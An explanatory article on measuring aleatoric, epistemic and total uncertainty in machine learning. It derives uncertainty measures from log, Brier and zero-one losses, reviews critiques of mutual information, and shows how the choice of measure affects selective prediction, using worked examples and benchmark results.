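# Choosing Measures of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty: What Benchmarks Show About Task Dependence

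## What uncertainty scores are and what they are used for

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far to trust each of a machine learning model's predictions. It usually produces an uncertainty score for each input, a number that is higher when the prediction is less reliable. A hospital can send the scans with the highest scores to a radiologist, and a team with a small annotation budget can have the highest-scoring images labeled first. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute these scores, and recent benchmarks show that the best choice depends heavily on what the score is used for.

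A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs might give the same output, 50% cat and 50% dog, for two photographs. One is so blurred that people also split evenly on it. The other is a sharp picture of a hairless cat, which few people would hesitate to identify, but the classifier's training photographs included no cats of that breed.

The blurred photograph is a case of *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome itself. It remains even if the true outcome probabilities are known, which here are 50/50. The hairless cat is a case of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and which more data or a better model could reduce. *Total* uncertainty, which many papers call predictive uncertainty, covers both. It is the expected loss of a prediction if the model's own probabilities are right, where loss is a numerical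 penalty that is larger for worse predictions. The model outputs 50/50 for both photographs, so their total uncertainty is the same.

In their much-cited introduction, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word. They grant that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who has to answer at once. It matters when a person can decline to answer or look for the missing information.

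Whether an input's uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the modeller's options. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, define uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a refined model, and as aleatoric otherwise. In a geometric example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes may overlap when each case has only one measured feature, and the uncertainty in the overlap is then aleatoric. Adding a second feature may separate the classes completely. Similarly, the blurred photograph would no longer be ambiguous if the camera had also recorded a sharper frame. However, a model with more features needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls.

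### Why one set of probabilities is not enough

An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. Those probabilities can express aleatoric uncertainty, but they don't indicate how well founded they are. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with two gamblers betting on a coin. One knows for certain that the coin is fair, while the other knows nothing about it and treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaging over the possible biases yields a probability of 1/2 for heads in both cases, so that probability can't be used to tell which gambler knows the odds.

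A *second-order distribution*, meaning a distribution over possible probability predictions, keeps the information that averaging removes. For the fair coin it is a single spike at 1/2, and for the unknown coin it is flat from 0 to 1. With neural networks, a small set of predictions usually approximates the full distribution. Suppose five separately trained networks classify the two photographs. For the blurred one, all five give "cat" a probability of 0.5. For the hairless cat, they give 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Both sets average 0.5, but only the predictions for the hairless cat are spread out.

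That is the intended behaviour, but it is not guaranteed. If training pushes all five networks towards the same mistake, they agree, and the spread is small where it should be large. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this on synthetic data with a known answer. In a region where the true curve was hard to learn and the noise was close to zero, an ensemble's epistemic estimate stayed low, and the systematic error appeared in its aleatoric estimate instead.

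### From model to decision

Producing and using an uncertainty score involves three steps. A *method* trains or modifies a model so that it represents its uncertainty. A *measure* is a formula that turns that uncertainty into one number. A *decision rule* then acts on the number. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the method and measure can largely be chosen separately, since any method that produces a set of differing predictions can be used with any measure that takes such a set as input.

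The simplest method uses a single, unmodified softmax network. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and keeps all their predictions. Monte Carlo (MC) Dropout trains one network and runs it many times on the same input, switching off a different random selection of units each time so that the predictions vary. A Laplace approximation takes a trained network and fits a Gaussian distribution around its weights, which is wider in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the training loss. Sampling from this distribution gives alternative networks. An evidential network outputs the parameters of a second-order distribution directly, in one pass. Density and distance methods don't use a second-order distribution. They score an input by how far it lies from the training data in the network's internal features. For example, the Mahalanobis method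 fits Gaussians to those features and measures the input's distance to them.

The methods differ a good deal in how much computation they need. An ensemble of five models needs five training runs. MC Dropout needs only one, but its repeated passes slow down prediction. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives a slowdown of about fifty-fold for fifty passes with one type of network.

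Different measures of uncertainty can be computed from the same set of predictions. One measures how uncertain the average prediction is, which gives the same high value for both photographs. Another averages the uncertainty of the individual predictions, which gives the highest possible value for the blurred photograph and a lower one for the hairless cat. A third measures how much the predictions differ, which gives zero for the blurred photograph. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared up to fourteen such formulas for a single method. It found that a method can perform worse with the formula it was proposed with than with another, so a poor result may be due to the measure rather than the method.

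A system usually withholds its prediction, flags the input, or requests a label when the uncertainty score exceeds a threshold or is among the highest. These decision rules depend only on how the score ranks the inputs, so a score can be useful even if its units have no meaning.

### What people use the scores for

Selective prediction lets a model abstain on its most uncertain inputs so that it makes fewer errors on the rest. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that come from a different source than the training data, such as a drawing of a face given to a system built to estimate age from photographs. Active learning picks the unlabelled examples whose labels would most improve the retrained model. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Estimating label ambiguity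 means predicting how much people would disagree about an input's label.

The two photographs show why one score can hardly serve all of these uses. For selective prediction, the model should withhold its answer on both, since it will be wrong about half the time on the blurred photograph and has no sound basis for an answer on the hairless cat. An OOD detector should flag only the hairless cat, while a score for label ambiguity should be high only for the blurred photograph. In active learning, a label for the hairless cat seems very useful, while another label for the blurred photograph would teach the model little, though experiments do not always support this intuition. Calibration differs somewhat from the other uses because it concerns groups of predictions, not how they are ranked. A weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but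 does not help identify the doubtful days.

### AUROC and rank correlation

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is one of two statistics that recur throughout the benchmarks. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector should give higher scores to unfamiliar images, which are the positive cases, than to familiar ones. It gives two unfamiliar images scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar images scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar image, the unfamiliar image scores higher in all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the AUROC. The AUROC can also measure how well a score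 identifies errors, with wrong predictions as the positive cases.

Label ambiguity comes in degrees rather than as positive and negative cases, so benchmarks compare it with uncertainty scores using Spearman's rank correlation. This measure replaces values with their ranks and calculates how well the two rankings agree, giving 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. For example, if people rank four photographs 1, 2, 3, 4 by ambiguity and a score ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the squared differences in rank add up to 2. For *n* items without ties, the formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Researchers also use rank correlation to check whether a model's aleatoric and epistemic estimates rise and fall together, and whether the same methods rank highest on two tasks.

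### Nobody observes the true uncertainty

A temperature forecast can be checked against a thermometer reading, but there is no comparable measurement for an uncertainty score. Most datasets contain one label per image, and a single label "cat" is consistent with both a true probability of 0.5 and a true probability of 1.

Epistemic uncertainty is even harder to estimate. A network can learn outcome probabilities because each training label is a draw from the true distribution, and predicting that distribution minimises a suitable loss. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), following a 2022 result by Bengs and colleagues, points out that no dataset contains draws from the second-order distribution, which is a distribution over those outcome probabilities, so a network cannot learn to predict it faithfully by minimising a loss on data.

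Researchers therefore judge measures by how well they perform on tasks. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) is typical. Because there is no ground truth, it assesses epistemic estimates through selective prediction and OOD detection. The reasoning is that a good estimate should be higher for misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones, and higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. But a model will often misclassify a blurred photograph however much it learns, so success at spotting errors is at best indirect evidence about epistemic uncertainty.

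Repeated labels, meaning several human labels for each input, make it possible to estimate the true outcome probabilities. The dataset CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small images, and the shares of the votes serve as the estimate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) uses such data to compute a model's *regret* on each input, which is its expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. This is the closest available approach to a direct check, but the reference is itself an estimate. Annotators also have gaps in their knowledge, and someone who had never seen a hairless cat might mislabel one. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark that also uses such data, explicitly leaves the annotators' own uncertainty aside and treats the voting as part of the process that generates the data.

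### Where the distinction came from

"Aleatoric" means "relating to chance" and "epistemic" means "relating to knowledge". Machine learning took the terms from risk analysis, where Hora used them in a 1996 paper that machine-learning authors still cite as a source for the distinction. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes how analysts used the distinction in an official safety assessment of a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. They separated the chance of disruptions at the site over 10,000 years from their own uncertainty about many of the model's inputs. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen discussed the distinction for engineering models in general in 2009, and Senge and colleagues applied it to machine learning in 2014, with medical decisions as their example.

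Kendall and Gal applied the idea to deep learning for computer vision in 2017. In one experiment they trained a network to estimate depth from photographs, using a quarter, a half and then all of a dataset. Its epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. On indoor scenes from another dataset, the epistemic variance of the fully trained network rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance did not rise. They concluded that epistemic uncertainty increases on unfamiliar data and aleatoric uncertainty does not. Their companion experiment fits that conclusion less well. They gave indoor pictures to a network trained to label the parts of road scenes, and its epistemic estimate rose almost ninefold, but its aleatoric estimate also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. The survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, published in a journal in 2021, then made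 the distinction widely known in the field.

As uncertainty scores developed, so did the expectation that one measure would be best. Mucsányi and colleagues recall that the first uncertainty methods for deep learning gave a single total estimate per prediction. Once researchers began splitting the total into aleatoric and epistemic parts, formulas based on entropy (a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes) became the default for all the parts. Jiménez and colleagues count almost 40,000 citations to the most prominent papers that propose ways of making the split. According to Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, later proposals typically claimed to be better than existing measures in general, without considering which purpose each measure suited. Such claims make sense if epistemic uncertainty is a single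 quantity, because some measure must then estimate it best, and any reasonable task should show which one.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) dispute that premise in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They show that researchers have used "epistemic" for different quantities, based on training-data density, information gain and variance, that need not agree. They replace the two-way split with an approach that starts from the decision someone has to make and the loss from getting it wrong. They argue that once the loss is fixed, the choice of an uncertainty measure is no longer arbitrary.

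## How a loss function determines an uncertainty measure

A loss function assigns a penalty to every combination of an action and an outcome. The loss someone expects from the action that looks best to them is a measure of how uncertain their beliefs are. DeGroot published this idea in 1962 and Dawid developed it in 1998. Bickford Smith and colleagues build their decision-based approach on it.

Suppose a repair will take 1, 2 or 9 days, and a customer who has to guess the duration considers all three equally likely. If the loss is the squared error, the best guess is the mean, 4 days, and the expected loss is (9 + 4 + 25)/3, or about 12.7, which is the variance of the customer's beliefs. If the loss is the absolute error, the best guess is the median, 2 days, and the expected loss is (1 + 0 + 7)/3, or about 2.7. The best guess and the amount of uncertainty both change with the loss, even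 though the beliefs are the same.

The action can also be a set of probabilities. Under the log loss, a forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who believes that rain has a 75% chance minimizes their expected loss by announcing 75%. That expected loss is −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25, or about 0.56, which is the Shannon entropy of their beliefs in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Variance and entropy are therefore the lowest expected losses in different decision problems, so two people with identical beliefs can both be right to use different measures.

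### Splitting the expected loss

The log loss is a *proper scoring rule*, a loss for probability predictions whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. It is strictly proper because every other prediction has a higher expected loss. With any proper scoring rule, the expected loss of a prediction is the sum of an entropy and a divergence. The entropy is the expected loss of predicting the true probabilities. The divergence is the extra expected loss of the actual prediction, also called its regret.

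For example, a model might give "cat" a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6. Its expected log loss is 0.98 nats, made up of an entropy of 0.67 and a divergence of 0.31, which for the log loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The Brier loss adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. Its expected value is 0.66, made up of an entropy of 0.48 and a divergence of 0.18. The zero-one loss is 1 if the model's top class is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its expected value is 0.4, all of it entropy, because a model that overstates the probability of the most likely class makes no more errors than one that predicts the true probabilities. The zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper.

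In practice nobody knows the true probabilities. Hofman and colleagues replace them with a second-order distribution, so each prediction of an ensemble member counts as a candidate for the truth. The best single prediction is then the average of the candidates. This is because the expected loss is linear in the true probabilities, so averaging the loss over all candidates gives the same result as treating their average as the truth. The three kinds of uncertainty follow from this:

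- Total uncertainty is the loss that the average prediction incurs, averaged over the candidates.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss that would remain if someone revealed the correct candidate before the prediction. Since nobody knows which candidate is correct, it is the average of their entropies.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, or how much loss the model could expect to avoid by learning the true probabilities.

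Kotelevskii and Panov (2024) independently arrived at the same family of measures in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. They start from a model's risk, meaning its expected loss on an input, and split it into Bayes risk and excess risk.

*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives the formulas for the three losses. In the table below, *p*ₖ is one member's probability for class *k*, *p̄*ₖ is the average of *p*ₖ over members, and *c* is the class with the highest *p̄*ₖ. "Mean" is the mean over members, and Σ is the sum over classes.

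| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −Σ *p̄*ₖ log *p̄*ₖ | mean of −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ | mean of Σ *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ/*p̄*ₖ) |
| Brier | 1 − Σ *p̄*ₖ² | mean of 1 − Σ *p*ₖ² | mean of Σ (*p*ₖ − *p̄*ₖ)² |
| Zero-one | 1 − max *p̄*ₖ | mean of 1 − max *p*ₖ | mean of max *p*ₖ − *p_c* |

The log loss produces the standard entropy-based measures, and its epistemic part is mutual information. Houlsby and colleagues introduced that formula to machine learning in 2011 as a rule for choosing which examples to label. The aleatoric part of the Brier loss is the chance of an error when the guess is a class drawn at random from the true probabilities. For the zero-one loss, it is the chance of an error when the guess is always the most likely class.

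### Two inputs that change places

Changing the loss can reverse how a model ranks its inputs by uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble of two networks sorts inputs into two classes. For input A the networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), and for input B they predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.45, 0.55). The average predictions are (0.75, 0.25) for A and (0.525, 0.475) for B.

| Loss | A: total | A: aleatoric | A: epistemic | B: total | B: aleatoric | B: epistemic |
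|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log (nats) | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 | 0.692 | 0.681 | 0.011 |
| Brier | 0.375 | 0.330 | 0.045 | 0.499 | 0.488 | 0.011 |
| Zero-one | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.425 | 0.050 |

Mutual information and the Brier measure give A more epistemic uncertainty than B, while the zero-one measure gives A none. Both networks give the first class the higher probability for A, so knowing which network is right would not change the predicted class. For B, each network gives a different class the higher probability. The average prediction picks the first class, but if the second network is right, that choice has a 55% chance of being wrong, compared with 45% for the second class. This difference is 0.10 for the second network and 0 for the first, so the zero-one measure gives B their average, 0.05.

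A graph of entropy against the probability of the first class explains the pattern. Each epistemic measure is the gap between the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the members, so it depends on how much the curve bends between the members' predictions. The Brier curve is a parabola, which bends equally everywhere. A's predictions are twice as far apart as B's, so its Brier epistemic uncertainty is exactly four times as high. The log-loss curve bends more sharply near 0 and 1, which raises the ratio for mutual information to about 5.6. The zero-one curve is a tent with straight sides and a peak at 0.5, so the gap is zero when all the members' predictions are on the same side of the peak. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) uses this kind of geometry to explain the differences between entropy-based and variance-based measures in general.

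The right order depends on the purpose. Someone who only needs the class label would gain more from resolving the disagreement about B, while an insurer who sets a price from the probability would gain more from learning whether A's probability is 60% or 90%. Two networks that give the same class probabilities of 51% and 99% produce a zero-one value of zero, so a value of zero does not mean that the model knows the true probabilities.

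### Objections to the entropy measures

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties they think any sound measure should have and argue that the entropy-based measures lack several of them. Their main example compares two people's beliefs about a coin. The first considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, which many statisticians treat as complete ignorance. The second knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Total uncertainty is 1 bit for both people, the same as the entropy of a fair coin. Mutual information is 0.28 bits for the first person and 1 bit, the highest possible value, for the second, who knows a good deal about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

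That description is fair, but the numbers make sense if epistemic uncertainty is the amount by which knowledge would reduce the loss. Learning which of the two trick coins it is would remove all uncertainty about the next toss, whereas learning the bias of the unknown coin would still leave 0.72 bits on average. The Brier and zero-one losses give the same order. The Brier measure is 0.17 for the unknown coin and 0.5 for the trick coin, and the zero-one measure is 0.25 for the unknown coin and 0.5 for the trick coin.

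Two of the proposed properties also conflict. One requires epistemic uncertainty to be highest for the uniform belief. The other, in its strict version, requires it to increase whenever a belief spreads out around the same average. The trick-coin belief is a spread-out version of the uniform belief, so no measure can satisfy both. Wimmer and colleagues state that mutual information violates the spreading requirement, but their example compares beliefs with different averages. Hofman and colleagues, who all worked on the earlier paper, later showed that no epistemic measure from a strictly proper scoring rule can fall when a belief spreads out around the same average.

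Another proposed property is that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when a belief shifts without changing its spread. Mutual information does violate it, at 0.039 bits for a uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7 and 0.043 bits for an equally wide one between 0.45 and 0.85. (Wimmer and colleagues report 0.04 and 0.08, which overstates the difference.) The Brier measure is the same for both beliefs, so this objection applies to the log loss but not to scoring rules in general.

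The objection to the aleatoric part is harder to answer. The average entropy of the candidates is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. For the unknown coin, the true value could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, and the estimate of 0.72 reflects the choice of a uniform belief, not evidence about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. If total and epistemic uncertainty have the same maximum value before any learning, the aleatoric part must be zero, even for a fair coin. They tested the measures by training ensembles and Laplace approximations on between 1% and 100% of two image datasets. They expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards its true value as the data grew, but in three of four cases it started high and fell, so it partly measured a lack of data.

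Another criticism is that a single number does not show which classes the model confuses. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives the example of disease grades, where confusing grade 0 with grade 1 is harmless but confusing it with grade 3 is dangerous. Two patients can have the same mutual information even if the model confuses grades 0 and 1 for one patient and grades 0 and 3 for the other. Unlike the log loss, a loss that penalizes some errors more than others would distinguish these cases.

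### Alternatives to mutual information

Some alternatives keep the log loss and change what the formula compares. Mutual information compares each member's prediction with the average prediction, which assumes that the average approximates the true distribution well. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) drops that assumption and averages the KL divergence over all pairs of members. The result is never lower than mutual information. It is 0.134 nats for input A and 0.023 nats for input B, about twice the mutual information for each.

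*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) extends this to a grid of nine measures. The prediction can come from one chosen network, the average, or a network picked at random, and the same three options can stand in for the truth. The choice of predicting model matters when a team trains an ensemble but deploys only one of its networks. For input A, the average divergence from the deployed network to the ensemble's members is 0.113 nats if the team deploys the first network and 0.156 if it deploys the second. In the paper's experiments, for tasks that depend on the predicting model, the measure that matched that model usually performed best.

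Kotelevskii and Panov derive four epistemic measures from each loss, depending on whether the average or the individual members represent the truth and the prediction. For the log loss and input A, the measures are 0.134, 0.063, 0.071 and 0. The last is 0 because it compares the average with itself. They found no version that was consistently best, and they explain that theory can't settle which to use because the best version depends on whether the model overestimates or underestimates its total risk on a given input, which nobody knows in advance.

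Other proposals change more than the comparison. Hofman and colleagues' overview for the *probly* library lists measures that add up the variance of each class probability and measures based on distances between distributions. It also covers *credal sets*, which are sets of candidate predictions without weights. A credal set represents complete ignorance about a coin as every probability of heads from 0 to 1, and a coin known to be fair as the single probability 0.5. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, which is 1 bit for complete ignorance and 0 for the fair coin. This fits the intuition of Wimmer and colleagues better than mutual information does. However, one outlying ensemble member can widen the set as much as many members that disagree.

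Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026), in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, raise a problem for scoring rules when the outcome is a continuous number and the user wants its most likely value, the mode. Heinrich has proved that no loss function makes the mode the best prediction in general, so an uncertainty measure can't be derived from one. Goring and colleagues instead measure uncertainty by the size of the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the probability. If a distribution has two narrow peaks far apart, its variance is large but this region is small. Their measure did well against variance and entropy in selective prediction tests.

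### What mutual information estimates

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can't distinguish all the quantities researchers want to know: how uncertain a model is now, how much new data would reduce that uncertainty, how well the model performs on real outcomes, and how variable those outcomes are. For example, papers have used "epistemic" both for uncertainty about a network's weights and for the part of its predictive uncertainty that more data would remove. These two differ because very different weights can produce the same predictions, so the weights can stay uncertain after the predictions have settled.

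Bickford Smith and colleagues define reducible uncertainty as the current uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after collecting new data. Calculating it requires a loss, a learning method and a plan for collecting the data. Mutual information only estimates the reduction that unlimited data would bring, and it relies on the model's own predictions of that data. For the coin of unknown bias, the estimate is 0.28 bits. The true reduction is zero if the coin is fair, because unlimited tosses would still leave the full 1 bit of uncertainty, and 1 bit if it has two heads. The estimate is right on average over the person's beliefs but can be far off for the actual coin. In simulations with simple models and exact Bayesian updating, they found that the errors were large when there was little data and shrank as the data grew.

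The plan for collecting data can matter even more. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which inputs come from two regions. All the training data comes from the first region, where labels are fair coin flips. In the second region, every label is the same, and a single hidden coin flip decided which. Mutual information for an input in the second region stays at 1 bit however much data arrives from the first region, but one label from the second region reduces it to zero. Young concludes from this that epistemic uncertainty can't be both mutual information and the part that more training data removes.

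Uncertainty can also shrink without new training data. A question such as "Who won the race?" becomes easier to answer when the user says which race they mean. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the aleatoric part into the loss that a clarification would remove and the loss that would remain. In a test of a small language model on 1,971 questions, some of them ambiguous, the clarification term identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the standard aleatoric measure and 0.54 for the standard epistemic measure. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the point more generally that what counts as irreducible in prediction depends on what the model can observe.

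Alamri and colleagues report that Sale and colleagues (2026) blame the failures on particular mathematical frameworks rather than on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty itself. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the distinction is clear once someone specifies the loss, the available inputs and the data they could collect, but a formula that leaves these out can't be expected to capture it.

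### When the beliefs are poor

The loss determines how to measure total uncertainty for given beliefs, but it cannot make those beliefs accurate. Suppose five networks all give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01 for a photograph of a dog. Total uncertainty is 0.056 nats with the log loss, 0.020 with the Brier loss and 0.01 with the zero-one loss, and all three epistemic measures are zero. The actual losses are 4.6, 1.96 and 1. The proof that a system should use its task loss to decide when to withhold predictions also takes the beliefs as given, so it does not guard against this error.

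To account for this problem, Alamri and colleagues add a "grounding" term to the members' average entropy and their disagreement. It measures how far the model's prediction is from the true probabilities. In the dog example, this term accounts for almost all of the problem, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the true probabilities. Labelled test data provides a partial check. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) shows that a calibrated model's average entropy equals its actual average log loss, so a gap between the two means the model is miscalibrated. However, a match on average does not show that the uncertainty is right for any particular input.

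The case for mutual information is strongest for an ideal Bayesian predictor. Paplhám and colleagues show that its mutual information equals its expected regret under the log loss. Real ensembles only approximate such a predictor, and Young proves that this approximation can fail in two opposite ways. If training leads every network to the same solution, their disagreement falls to zero even when the true mutual information is positive. If the networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement can reflect their random initial weights, with a training setting determining its scale. In one experiment, the ensemble's estimate fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed constant.

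The training loss also affects how well a measure works. Kotelevskii and Panov trained ensembles of 20 networks with different losses, then computed measures derived from the training loss and from other losses. Measures that matched the training loss were consistently good at detecting errors and unfamiliar images, while the others sometimes did poorly. Matching isn't always possible, because the zero-one loss has no useful gradient for training a neural network.

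For some inputs, it is unclear what accurate beliefs would be. Kotelevskii and Panov give the example of giving a photograph of a pigeon to a classifier trained only to distinguish cats from dogs. The photograph has no meaningful true probability of being a cat, so the expected loss of a prediction is undefined for any choice of loss.

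## Withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong

In 1970, Chow published the standard rule for deciding when a model should withhold a prediction. Each withheld prediction incurs a fixed loss, such as the price of a radiologist's time, and the model answers only if the expected loss from answering is no greater. With the zero-one loss, the expected loss from answering is the probability of an error. If the loss from withholding is a fifth of the loss from an error, the model should answer when its top class has a probability of at least 80%.

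The rule is optimal because a decision about one input doesn't affect any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input gives the lowest total. Chow assumed that the model's probabilities are the true ones, which leaves only aleatoric uncertainty. Franc and Paplham (2025) explain in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* that the rule keeps its form when a Bayesian model has to learn from limited data. The model's average prediction then replaces the true probabilities, so the rule compares the loss from withholding a prediction with the model's total uncertainty.

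Often nobody can assign a penalty to a withheld answer. A clinic might instead set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible. Or it might have enough radiologists to review a tenth of its scans and want the lowest error rate on the rest. Paplhám and colleagues point out that earlier work showed all these versions have the same solution, which is to withhold an answer when its expected loss exceeds a threshold. Only the threshold differs, so a team can choose its uncertainty measure before it knows the penalty or the review capacity.

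### Risk-coverage curves

Coverage is the share of inputs that a model answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those inputs. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes the trade-off between them, in which withholding more answers lowers the risk but also the coverage. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off for every possible threshold.

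Suppose a classifier labels five photographs, and its answers, from least to most uncertain, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Its error rate is 0 if it answers only the first one or two photographs, 1/3 if it answers three, 1/4 if it answers four and 2/5 if it answers all five. The average of these five error rates, about 0.197, is the area under the curve. An uncertainty score that ranked both errors last would reduce the area to 0.13, and a random order would give 0.4 on average.

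Some papers plot the same information differently. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, use an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy against the share of rejected inputs. A loss-rejection curve plots the average loss instead. With the zero-one loss, the area under the accuracy curve is 1 minus the area under the risk curve.

The area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. The curves for different uncertainty measures can cross, so the best measure may depend on how many inputs the system rejects. A clinic that can review a tenth of its scans should compare error rates at 90% coverage. The area is more useful to researchers who don't know what threshold others will use.

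### Matching the measure to the task loss

Hofman and colleagues prove which order of inputs gives the lowest expected area. Suppose a model accepts *n* inputs one after another, with an expected loss of *c*ⱼ on the *j*th. After *k* inputs, its average loss is (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ)/*k*, and the area is the mean of these averages for *k* from 1 to *n*. Since *c*ⱼ counts towards every average from the *j*th onwards, its weight in the sum of these averages is 1/*j* + 1/(*j*+1) + … + 1/*n*. For four inputs, the weights are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25.

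Because the weights decrease, the area is smallest when the inputs are in order of increasing expected loss. If an input with a larger expected loss comes before one with a smaller expected loss, swapping them reduces the weighted sum by the difference in weights times the difference in expected losses. This result is called the rearrangement inequality.

The expected loss in this proof depends on the true outcome probabilities. A model's own estimate of that loss is total uncertainty calculated with the task loss, so the score should be this quantity rather than its aleatoric or epistemic part. Hofman and colleagues add that researchers often use these curves to judge aleatoric and epistemic measures too, which tests those measures on a task they don't suit.

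A system can reject the wrong input if its uncertainty measure is based on a loss that doesn't match the task. Suppose two inputs have average predictions of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Their entropies are 0.69 and 0.95 nats, so a system that uses entropy rejects the second input first. But the first has the higher expected error, 0.5 against 0.4, so if the system may answer only one of them and only errors matter, it should answer the second. Entropy is higher for the second input because the remaining probability is spread over two classes, which doesn't affect the chance that the top class is wrong. The Brier measure also rates the second input as more uncertain, at 0.56 against 0.50.

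This conflict can't arise with only two classes, because the log, Brier and zero-one measures of total uncertainty all rise as the top probability falls towards one half. They therefore rank all inputs in the same order.

Hofman and colleagues tested the idea on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from map data. They trained a random forest of 20 decision trees, each with a maximum depth of 5, and treated the trees as an ensemble. They also used deeper trees on a dataset of poker hands. The table shows the area under the loss curve, averaged over three runs, when they rejected inputs based on total uncertainty. Lower values are better.

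| Dataset | Task loss | Log measure | Brier measure | Zero-one measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | Log | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| Covertype | Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| Covertype | Zero-one | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
| Poker Hand | Log | 0.736 | 0.734 | 0.764 |
| Poker Hand | Brier | 0.295 | 0.286 | 0.290 |
| Poker Hand | Zero-one | 0.171 | 0.159 | 0.156 |

The clearest support comes from Covertype with the zero-one loss, where the matching measure reduces the area from 0.234 to 0.204, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.004. For the log and Brier losses, the matching measure ties with the best alternative. On the poker data, the advantage for the zero-one loss is no larger than the standard deviation. The results support the theory mainly for the zero-one loss, although Hofman and colleagues say that the results validate it.

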